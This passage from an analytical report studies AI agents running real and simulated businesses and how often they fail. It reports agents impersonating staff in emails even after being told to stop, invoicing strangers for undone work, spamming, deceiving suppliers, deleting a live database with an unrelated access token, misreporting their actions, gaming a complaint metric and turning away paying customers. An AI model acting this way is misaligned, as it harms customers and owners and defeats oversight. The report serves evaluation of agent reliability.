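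The extra firms were small, and entry by firms above the usual starting size for their industry did not change. In Crunchbase, a database of innovative companies, startups in exposed fields began with about one fewer employee; the average was 4.6. Of the startups founded since 2023 that Bena and colleagues could classify, 43% offered products that depend on AI. A rise in this kind of business is weak evidence about people who use AI to run an ordinary shop.

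Founders in exposed fields became less likely to have been managers, and slightly less educated. But their previous pay did not fall relative to that of other founders, and they more often came from fast-growing employers. Bena and colleagues conclude that these people started businesses because they saw opportunities, not because they lost their jobs. That seems reasonable for the founders they observed, but they found career histories for only about a third of the Crunchbase startups. A copywriter who lost her job and now sells candles online is unlikely to be in that sample. Also, a good salary is evidence that someone was good at her job, which is different from judging a new business accurately.

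Cao and Bhatia (2025), in *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also found that people without management experience responded most to AI. They compared Product Hunt categories whose products relied heavily on AI with categories whose products did not. First launches rose 42% more in the heavy-use categories. The effect was twice as large for founders who had not been managers in their last job as for those who had, and the same held for founders without a business degree. Technical expertise made no significant difference to who launched.

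AI had almost no effect on the average venture's chance of raising venture capital, but it improved the chances of founders with technical backgrounds. Few small operators seek venture capital, so the result applies more to software startups than to shops.

The shift towards founders without management experience matters for delegation because someone who has never managed a business may turn to AI for work she cannot judge, such as pricing or contracts. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners missed far more of the hidden defects than experts did. If the same applies to business decisions, AI is attracting founders who are least able to check its work.

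### One-person businesses in the official figures

Product Hunt and Crunchbase mostly cover technology, but most small operators work in other fields. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) estimates that at least four million Americans used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan or run a business. Among those already running one, the largest groups were in professional services (22%) and retail (21%).

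Government records cover these people better. Nasdaq analysed applications for the tax number that most new American businesses need. According to Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom*, applications from one-person businesses rose by more than 20% from early 2025, while those from businesses likely to hire stayed roughly flat. By August 2026, Normyle put the increase at about 90,000 applications a month.

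Nearly half of that growth came from industries that use a lot of AI, but some of the overall growth reflects a change in tax policy that pushed people who sell on sites such as Etsy and eBay to register. So the woman who sells outdoor clothing could have traded for years and still appear as a new business in 2025. Normyle also says some founders may have given up looking for a job.

In *AI and the American Workforce*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Palagashvili (2026) compares business applications across sectors. Between early 2024 and early 2026, applications that gave no sign of plans to hire rose 26.8% in four sectors exposed to AI, including finance and professional services, but fell 0.4% in construction and wholesale trade. Palagashvili calls the pattern descriptive, not causal, because other factors could have affected either group. The data also don't show which applicants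 saw an opportunity and which could not find work.

An application also doesn't mean that a business is operating. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* for October 2026 reports 501,609 applications, of which the bureau expects 27,867 (5.6%) to lead to a business with a payroll within a year. Many of the rest will be real one-person businesses, but nobody knows how many will make a sale.

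Asking founders gives a much lower estimate of AI's effect. *2026 New Business Formation* (Terrazas, 2026), which draws on a survey of 1,051 founders by the payroll company Gusto, reports that 60% of new owners had used AI to help launch. But Gusto's *A gender gap is emerging at the frontier of AI-enabled entrepreneurship* (2026) estimates that only about 174,000 of the more than five million businesses started in 2025, or about 3%, very likely would not exist without AI. The figure is rough because people are not very good at saying what they would have done otherwise. If it is anywhere near right, most founders who used AI to launch would probably have started their businesses without it.

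### Less money in the middle, more at the top

Revenue figures are scarcer, and the most striking ones come from Stripe, which has a commercial interest in people starting businesses. It processes payments and runs Atlas, a service that sets up companies for founders. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026), an article on Stripe's website, compares solo founders who used Atlas. Their median revenue in the first six months was 23% lower in 2025 than in 2024, while revenue at the top decile was 19% higher. Over the four years to 2025, top-decile revenue rose from about 34 times the median to 61 times.

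Stripe's article ends with an advertisement for Atlas, and stories of lone founders getting rich help Stripe sell it. The falling median is easier to believe because it doesn't help sell Atlas. However, Stripe gives no dollar amounts for either group, and its figures measure revenue rather than profit.

An influx of beginners could explain the drop in Stripe's median even if no existing founder did worse. Suppose five founders earn $500, $1,000, $2,000, $5,000 and $50,000, so that the median is $2,000. If two more people start businesses and earn nothing and $100, the median drops to $1,000, although the original five earn the same as before. Weak newcomers alone could not explain the rise at the top, because they would pull the top decile down as well. Either the best founders were doing better or some of the newcomers were very good.

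Solo founders also seem to fall behind teams over time. They earned more at first, but after 24 months the top decile of teams made 53% more than the top decile of solo founders.

### Overconfidence or cheap experiments?

Many more people are launching products. Most of them drop the product or earn little, and a few do very well. One would expect this pattern if AI had brought in many overconfident founders, but also if founders were sensibly running cheap trials.

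Suppose an app would earn its founder $20,000 if it caught on and nothing otherwise. A few years ago, she would have paid a programmer $5,000 and spent 100 hours of her own time, worth $4,000 at $40 an hour. At a total cost of $9,000, the app was worth trying only if its chance of success was above 45%. With AI, she pays $600 for a three-month subscription and spends 50 hours, so the total cost falls to $2,600 and any chance above 13% is enough. Founders who judged their chances perfectly would now launch plenty of apps with a one in five chance of success, and four out of five of those would fail. Marc Lou, a founder quoted by Carey, has started 34 companies alone, probably without expecting each one to succeed.

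The overconfidence reading can hold even if people are no vainer than before, because a lower price lets in optimists who previously could not afford to act on their optimism. AI may also make a business look easy to a founder who overlooks that it looks just as easy to everyone else. The same mistake crowded the easy contests in Cain and colleagues' experiments. She might also count the subscription but forget her own hours, which in the example would make a 3% chance of success look good enough when she needs 13%.

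The evidence leans slightly towards founders running experiments. Founders on Product Hunt seem to move on quickly, as people running experiments would, but they did so before AI too, and disappointed optimists also give up. Kim and colleagues found that solo founders' products became about 4% more unusual relative to teams' products, judging by the combinations of tags that described them. That looks like experimentation, though a new technology brings new combinations whatever its users are thinking.

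The average return would be a better test, but Stripe's article gives the median and the top decile, not the average. The average could have risen while the median fell. More importantly, none of these datasets measures founders' beliefs. They record launches, registrations, careers and payments, so a founder who gave herself a 15% chance of success looks the same in them as one who was certain she would succeed.

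The calculation that makes these experiments look cheap also assumes that the founder can lose only what she puts in. That is true of an app nobody downloads, but may not be true of a shop where an agent can issue refunds and order stock. If there is a one in five chance that the agent makes a $5,000 mistake during the trial, the expected cost rises from $2,600 to $3,600, and she needs an 18% chance of success instead of 13%. A founder who judges her market correctly can still start a business she shouldn't if she underestimates how often her agent fails.

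### Stores that AI would supposedly run

One group of owners got their inflated expectations from the company that sold them their stores. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused Ascend Ecom of charging people tens of thousands of dollars to open stores on sites such as Amazon, Walmart and Etsy. Buyers then had to spend tens of thousands more on stock. The company had told them that its "cutting edge" AI tools would soon bring in thousands of dollars a month in passive income. The FTC estimates that buyers lost at least $25 million, and a proposed court order would ban the operators from selling business opportunities.

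The FTC has brought several similar cases. In August 2023 it sued the owners of Automators AI, who later agreed to surrender millions of dollars in assets. In June 2024 it sued FBA Machine, whose customers lost more than $15 million on supposedly AI-powered stores, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Shuts Down Online Storefront Scheme, Secures Ban and Asset Forfeiture*. In March 2025 it sued Click Profit, which had promised to create and run stores for its customers. A settlement permanently bans Click Profit's operators from the industry. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Click Profit advertised an "AI supercomputer", and most customers earned little or nothing. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts customers' losses at $14 million or more.

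These schemes are too small to explain much of the boom. If a typical buyer lost $50,000, Ascend Ecom, FBA Machine and Click Profit together had about 1,100 customers, while Americans file around half a million business applications a month. The cases also don't show how well a real AI agent runs a store, since the FTC alleges that the sellers' claims were false.

The buyers' mistake was to trust the sellers' description of a system without any record of its failures to check it against. Players in Camerer and Lovallo's game made a different mistake, betting too much on their own skill. Advice to be more modest about their own abilities would not have protected the buyers, because the sellers had promised them that no skill was needed.

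## How often do AI agents fail when they run a business?

Since 2025, several companies have given AI agents real money and customers and published the results, so owners no longer have to rely on sellers' promises to judge an agent. Owners would want to know q, the share of tasks that go wrong without anyone catching them, but most of these trials measure profit instead. They do show what agents get wrong, what the mistakes cost and who catches them.

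### A shop in an office

In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge and posed as the wholesaler.

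Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, and it refused orders for harmful ones, but the shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink, which sells online for $15, and Claudius promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Its worst losses came from metal cubes, which it priced without finding out what they cost.

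Corrections didn't last, either. Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. An owner who catches a mistake like this may reasonably assume, as she would with an employee, that she has fixed it, and stop checking for it.

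The second phase went better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave it software for tracking customers, a web browser and a display of what it had paid for each item. It also required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

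Anthropic considers the compulsory research one of the most effective changes. That is plausible, but the models, tools and instructions all changed during the same months, and the customers had grown tired of haggling, so it is unclear how much of the improvement an owner would get by upgrading only the model.

Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent that had to approve its financial decisions, but this did little good. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots.

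People still had to step in from time to time to correct the agents' mistakes. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Most shop owners have never heard of that law. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and again an employee intervened. A person also had to approve every purchase, because Claudius had no way to pay for anything itself.

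Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated the agent running their own machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson is much more positive about the office shop. He told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that he now doubts people could do much better. His company builds these systems, so he has reason to be enthusiastic, but Anthropic's own figures also show a large improvement. However, the shop has the advantage of customers who work in the building and mostly want the experiment to succeed, even if some also want free items.

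### A café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000. Baristas made the coffee and served customers, and Mona did almost everything else, from hiring the baristas to ordering the bread. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained permits for outdoor seating.

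The AI agent, Mona, was much worse at routine ordering. Some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

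The baristas saw these mistakes because the boxes arrived where they worked. The woman who sells outdoor clothing online would have nobody else to notice them, and if a supplier ships directly to her customers, she may never see the boxes herself.

In a more serious failure, Mona sent emails to the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona did the same thing under another colleague's name after Andon Labs told it to stop.

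By May, the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, although much of the spending went on one-time setup costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Over two months it took in about $9,000 and had about $15,000 in supplier bills. Andon Labs then changed the model. In November, the café still wasn't making a profit. On most days it had fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the AI model cost at least as much to run as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

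Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, which opened before the café. In a September 2026 article linked on Slashdot, a reporter for the local news site SFGATE described finding no customers, nothing useful for sale and a business losing money fast. The reporter visited only once, so it may have been an unusually bad day.

Losses like these are hard to blame entirely on the agent. Plenty of cafés with human managers lose money in their first year, and one that sells to ten people a day would lose money even with perfect bread orders. Andon Labs calls the café a controlled test, not a commercial venture, and employs the baristas itself so that their livelihoods don't depend on Mona. For someone deciding whether to let an agent order stock, the bread and glove orders are more useful evidence than the café's losses.

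### Agents told to make money

Bottleneck Labs, another company that experiments with AI-run businesses, gave its agents more freedom. In its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took over a live iPhone app for 24 hours. The agent had $350 and an unlocked computer, and was told to grow the business as much as possible. The app went from 61 users to 66 but brought in no new revenue, and the agent's cash fell to $250.50.

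The company then repeated the exercise with seven models, giving each $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that none earned anything. The Qwen 3.8 agent sent so much email that its providers blocked it. It then invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The Grok 4.5 agent collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Another agent was inactive for more than 40 hours straight.

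Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. A small operator whose agent did this might first hear of it from an angry stranger or her payment processor. She would probably give narrower instructions than "make as much money as possible". That instruction tends to encourage aggressive behaviour, but nobody told the agent to bill people for nothing.

The seven agents spent about $360 on real transactions and about $2,800 on running the models, or about $400 per agent, which is more than each had to invest. An owner who pays by usage has to subtract the cost of running the model from the $20 she hopes to save on each task.

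### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The most recent trial used three of the strongest models available: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had each model devise and start five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. All fifteen businesses lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a browser and email. The agents had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and offer something a customer couldn't get from a chatbot. They were not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them or to use human help, though GPT-6.2 Astra asked for help 21 times.

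| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it did less than the other agents. Its advertising came to only $65 for each business. It would not agree to the terms of service of websites that its businesses needed, and it turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. An agent like this is unlikely to ruin a shop owner, but it would not save the owner much work.

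Claude Fable 5.2 sold the most and also had the worst result. Its business printing funeral programmes took in $338 from two orders but lost $503, so it must have spent about $840.

Three days is too short to tell whether a business works. New businesses usually pay for advertising before they have many customers. A person with the same $1,000 and rules might well have lost money too, but Andon Labs did not run a human group for comparison. All twelve sales came through Google Ads, since the agents could not approach anyone directly. Faisal also points out that the holiday season skewed the market.

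Fable might have come close to breaking even if it had converted clicks into sales as well as a typical business run by people. It turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for such a business. At 4%, with the same clicks and mix of orders, its revenue would have been about $1,640 instead of $698. That would have reduced the combined loss on its five businesses from $1,013 to about $70, before the cost of filling the extra orders and of running the model, which Andon Labs left out. Andon Labs concludes that leading models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

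The agents' conduct is informative even over three days. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. A longer trial could turn the losses into profits, but it would also give Neon more chances to enter false information. The ban on contacting strangers also removed the temptation to send spam, as happened in Bottleneck Labs' trial. An agent working without that rule could behave worse.

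### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In trials, researchers choose how much money to put at risk. But in April 2026, outside any trial, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking management software to car-rental firms.

According to Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the job.

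Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses. But Railway's tokens were not limited to one kind of action, so this one also let the agent delete data. The agent assumed without checking that the volume belonged only to the test copy, but it held the live database. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

The backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. The newest separate copy was three months old. Customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the old copy and helped its clients reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the lost data within days.

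The agent guessed wrong about what a volume contained. The mistake became a disaster because the token gave the agent too many permissions, the system didn't require confirmation, and the backups were stored with the original data. An owner can limit an agent's permissions and keep a backup elsewhere, even if she can't make the agent guess better. But she might not know she needs to, because if she believes she has backups, she has already counted on them when estimating how much she could lose in a failure. Crane's losses would have been far larger if Railway had not found the data.

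### Twenty-three kinds of failure

One incident cannot show which failures are typical. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts made in eight Reddit communities about AI from January 2025 to June 2026, and looked for complaints about how agents carried out delegated work. They developed a list of 23 kinds of failure, then used an AI model to sort the posts. The model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

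| Group | Share of reported failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%); using far more than the job needs (9.1%); stopping too soon (4.5%) |
| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%); departing from the agreed plan (11.5%); planning unwanted work (1.8%); keeping to an outdated plan (0.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%); misdescribing files or systems (3.2%); misdescribing its own tools (3.1%); misusing references (0.8%) |
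| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Working outside the task (7.5%); taking consequential steps without asking (4.2%); bypassing security (1.3%); asking needlessly (1.2%); leaving its role (0.8%); overusing or over-empowering other agents (0.6%) |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Sounding too certain (3.6%); giving in to the user against the evidence (1.4%); flattery or excessive apology (1.3%); grading its own work generously (0.5%) |
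| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealing data to people or systems that should not have it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Meeting the target while missing its purpose |

The trials contain many of these failures. The agent that slept for 40 hours kept running without making progress, and Claudius kept offering discounts after agreeing to stop. The PocketOS agent worked outside its task and took a consequential step without asking. One Reddit post described a customer-service agent that had learned to improve its speed score by marking complaints as resolved before customers confirmed that their problems were fixed. A shop owner who judges her agent by how many complaints it closes could have the same problem and mistake it for good performance.

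The shares may not apply to shops. Most of the posts came from communities where people discuss coding or run AI models on their own computers. Mittal and colleagues also left out cases in which the agent wasn't able to do the job, so the table would not include an agent that can't work out the right refund.

A survey of 73 experienced users suggests that people are poor at recalling their own agents' failures unprompted. When asked to describe a failure they had experienced, only 36 gave a specific one, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. But when the researchers showed participants written examples, every kind was familiar to at least some of them from experience. Of the 16 who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. An owner who asks a friend whether the friend's agent has ever gone wrong is also relying on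 unprompted recall.

Fewer users reported having experienced the kinds of failure they thought hard to notice (a rank correlation of 0.46 between noticeability and experience), and these tended to be the most severe. Only 5 of 17 had known an agent to bypass a security control, which participants rated as the most severe failure. A survey of users can't show whether agents rarely do this or do it more often without being noticed.

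People who had experienced a kind of failure also rated it as less serious than did people who had only read about it, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned from experience that such failures are manageable. But the participants were all frequent users of agents, so anyone who had stopped using agents after losing a database would not have qualified for the study.

### The missing denominator

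Incident reports can't show how often AI agents fail, because they cover only some of the failures and don't count the tasks delegated. About 2.7% of the Reddit posts described a failure, but nobody knows how many tasks those posts represent, so the figure is not a failure rate per task.

The failure rate can't be calculated from the posts alone, because we don't know what share of failures users post about. The posts came from 82,951 people. If each delegated ten tasks a week for the 18 months of the study, they delegated about 65 million tasks in all. The 4,367 posts would then imply a failure rate of about 0.007% if users posted about every failure, 0.7% if they posted about one in a hundred, and 7% if they posted about one in a thousand. The shop owner breaks even at 0.4%, so the posts are compatible with both an agent she should obviously use and one that would ruin her.

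The numerator is unreliable as well. People write about a deleted database and pass the story on, but hardly anyone writes about a refund that was $12 too high, so disasters look more common than they are. Failures that nobody notices produce no posts, so failures of the kind that q is meant to count go missing. These two biases don't cancel out in any predictable way. Mittal and colleagues found essentially no relation between how often Reddit users reported each kind of failure and how many survey participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03), and they say that their Reddit figures don't measure frequency.

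The business trials come closer to giving a failure rate, because the researchers logged everything the agents did. Bottleneck Labs counted 1,129 actions by its first agent, but one task can take many actions, and the researchers didn't report the share of tasks that went wrong in any of these trials. Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment has a denominator, but the researchers planted the defects, so it measures how well people catch errors rather than how often agents make them.

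Even a careful count of failures would apply only to one agent doing one kind of work. The same office shop went from losing money to making it within months, and a machine that handled Anthropic's staff as customers went bankrupt when journalists used it. An owner who reads that agents fail on 1% of tasks still needs to know which agent was measured, what tools and instructions it had, and what sort of customers it dealt with.

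### Capability and reliability

Agents are improving quickly, so some old failure records are out of date. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which sold metal cubes at a loss in 2025, is several generations behind the models in the December 2026 trial. But the usual measures of progress mostly track capability, or what an agent can do, rather than reliability, or how consistently it does it.

The evaluator METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half of the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on hard tasks with checkable answers. But a 50% success rate is far too low for issuing refunds.

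Shorter tasks should go better. Suppose the agent is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of work. Its chance of completing a task of length t, with a time horizon of h, is then

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Even an agent with a 27-hour horizon, which completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, errs on about 1.3% of the shop owner's half-hour tasks. If she catches four errors in ten, as the programmers did, the share of tasks with an uncaught error (q) is about 0.8%, but she needs it below 0.4%. The agent could therefore lose her an average of about $18 per task.

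By the same formula, if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 87 hours in about six months, and the agent's error rate on half-hour tasks will fall to 0.4% even without checking. This may be too optimistic, because METR's tasks are mostly software, and it is easier to tell whether a program works than whether a price is sensible. Some errors also don't depend on task length. An agent that has misread the returns policy can get a two-minute refund wrong as easily as a two-hour one.

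Customers can mislead an agent, and so can its owner. Google DeepMind researchers gave the model Gemini 3.1 Pro plausible but wrong advice on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports that the model's pass rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, and that a warning to watch for bad suggestions restored only part of the loss. Newer models may be harder to mislead, but an owner who delegates pricing because she doesn't understand it is likely to give bad advice.

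Agents look much better in simulated businesses than in real ones. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year with a starting balance of $500, and GPT-6 Astra finishes with an average of about $15,500. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in the December trial, which gave it three days with a new business. The two tests are very different, so the trial doesn't show that the simulation is wrong, but an owner can learn little from a high simulation score about how the agent would do in her shop.

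Some of those simulated profits came from behaviour a business owner would not want. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models made money and deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. Measured by bank balance, all of this counts as success, but a real supplier might stop delivering or sue.

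People also change what they ask of agents as the agents improve. Mittal and colleagues found that complaints about instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures over the 18 months, while the share about time and resources rose. They suggest that agents became better at following instructions, so users gave them larger and more complicated jobs. Under the formula above, if an owner doubles the length of the jobs she delegates each time the horizon doubles, the failure rate will stay the same and each failure will probably cost her more.

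## Do founders overestimate the agents they use?

Testing whether founders overestimate their agents requires asking the founders how often the agents fail and then counting the failures. The business trials logged what agents did, but nobody compared the logs with an owner's expectations. Studies of founders cover expectations but have no record of what the agents did. The most direct of these studies is *Delegating to AI* (2026), a Harvard Business School working paper by Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning, which surveyed 199 founders of technology startups in North America.

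### What founders believe about AI in customer service

These founders knew AI well. Most of their firms produced software, and 66% sold something with a generative AI component. The firms had 16 employees on average, and more than half had raised venture capital.

Colaiacovo and Koning asked the founders how often AI could handle customer-service inquiries as well as a skilled person. They also asked the founders how likely they would be to give this work to different arrangements. The average answers were 74.2% for a person working with AI, 42.2% for a person alone and 39.3% for AI alone. These add up to more than 100% because founders rated each arrangement separately.

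The researchers then showed each founder either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance in customer service, chosen at random. Founders who saw the optimistic version rated AI about 5 percentage points higher than those who saw the pessimistic one, and were about 4 points more likely to delegate to AI alone. If the information worked only by changing beliefs, each extra point in a founder's rating of AI raised the chance of delegating by about 0.8 points. A founder who overrated AI by 10 points would then be about 8 points more likely to let it answer customers alone.

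Founders' beliefs about AI's ability still did not explain most of the variation in whether they delegated to it. Founders who agreed that AI could match a skilled person on about half of inquiries disagreed sharply about whether to let it work alone. Some may have worried about their reputation or wanted to keep hearing complaints themselves.

Colaiacovo and Koning did not compare the founders' beliefs with how often real agents failed, so a founder who said that AI could match a skilled person on half of her inquiries could have been right, too optimistic or too pessimistic. Her answer also isn't an estimate of the AI's failure rate, because an AI can write a clumsier reply than a skilled person and still solve the customer's problem.

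The founders' estimates of how much labour AI saved them have the same limitation. On average, they thought they would need 55% more employees to do the same work without generative AI, but the median was 17% and the most common answer was zero. Founders who had formally built AI into their firm's work put the figure at 91.4%, compared with 24% for those whose staff used it informally. AI may really save more labour when a firm reorganises around it, but the founders who reorganised may also have been the ones who already thought most highly of it.

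These founders most liked having a person work with the AI, but a small operator can't easily copy that arrangement. The woman who sells outdoor clothing would have to work with the AI on customer service herself, and she bought the agent to free up those hours.

### How delegation selects optimists

Owners who delegate can be overconfident as a group even if owners in general are not, because random errors in judgment make those who overestimate the agent more likely to delegate. The same selection affects who enters a market. Suppose three owners consider an agent that fails on 5% of tasks. They estimate its failure rate at 2%, 5% and 8%, so their average estimate is correct. Each success saves $20 and each failure costs $480, so delegation pays only if the failure rate is below 4%. Only the owner who estimated 2% delegates. She expects to gain an average of $10 per task but loses an average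 of $5.

A researcher who surveyed the agent's users would meet only her, and would conclude that owners underestimate failure by three points.

Users can also be overconfident about an agent that is worth using. Suppose the agent fails on 3% of tasks and the three owners estimate the rate at 0%, 3% and 6%. The two with the lower estimates delegate. Their estimates average 1.5%, half the true rate, but both owners gain $5 a task. Evidence that users underestimate failures is therefore not enough to show that they should stop delegating.

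An owner can make this mistake even when no other owners are involved. If she tries three agents that each fail on 5% of tasks, but they seem to her to fail on 2%, 5% and 8%, she will buy the one that seemed best and underestimate its failure rate. She can make the same mistake when choosing which jobs to hand over, since she will tend to pick those on which the agent happened to impress her.

The effect is stronger when people's decisions follow their beliefs more closely. Biswas and colleagues found a weaker link between beliefs and decisions for questions about images, where most people delegated anyway. General trust in automation also made people delegate more, but knowing more about AI made no reliable difference.

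The Harvard study suggests that founders' decisions follow their beliefs only loosely, which would weaken the selection. Suppose 300 owners consider the agent that fails on 5% of tasks, with 100 holding each of the three estimates. If they all act on their estimates, only the 100 who estimate 2% delegate. If half of each group instead ignore their estimates and toss a coin, 125 owners delegate: 50 because they believe the failure rate is 2%, and 75 because of the coin toss. Their average estimate is 3.8%, so they underestimate the failure rate by 1.2 points instead of 3.

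A careful owner could allow for errors in her own judgment of agents. Suppose that a third of the agents on sale fail on 2% of tasks, a third on 5% and a third on 8%. Her impression of an agent is right half the time, and otherwise it is equally likely to match either of the other two kinds. Of the agents that seem to fail on 2% of tasks, half really do, a quarter fail on 5% and a quarter fail on 8%. Their average failure rate is 4.25%, just above her limit of 4%, so she should turn down even the agents that impress her most. If she trusts her impressions, she will delegate to these agents and lose an average of $1.25 a task.

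Her impressions are right on average across all the agents, so she isn't a general optimist. Her mistake is overprecision.

### Does self-confidence carry over to an agent?

People who overrate their own prospects might also overrate an agent that works for them. There is little evidence on this, and it is mixed.

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people with more confidence in themselves relied on the AI slightly less. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found the opposite tendency among 20 professionals at a large technology company. The researchers scored participants' data-science expertise from their own reports of their experience, habits and confidence. Those with higher scores were more willing to trust an agent with data-science work (a correlation of 0.51). With 20 people, the true correlation could plausibly be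 anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

The two findings may be compatible. Biswas and colleagues made participants choose between the AI's answer and their own, so self-confidence was a reason to reject the AI. The professionals were going to direct an agent and review its work, and someone who believes she can spot an agent's mistakes sees less risk in delegating to it. A shop owner usually directs and reviews her agent too, so if she overrates her ability to instruct and check it, she may well overrate what it will do for her.

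Neither study involved entrepreneurs deciding about their own businesses. A better test would be to have founders forecast both their sales and their agents' failures, then check whether those who overestimated their sales also underestimated the failures.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR compared how developers expected AI to affect the time their work took with its actual effect. They did not measure failures. The 16 developers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real jobs they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each job, though developers could still choose to work without it when it was allowed.

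The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, jobs took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate. Experts in economics predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the effect of AI varies between groups of developers as much as treatment effects vary in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, a repeat of the trial could find that developers using AI take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. The developers' misjudgment is much better established. Even if AI had slowed them by only 2%, they would have been wrong by 22 points about work they had just done.

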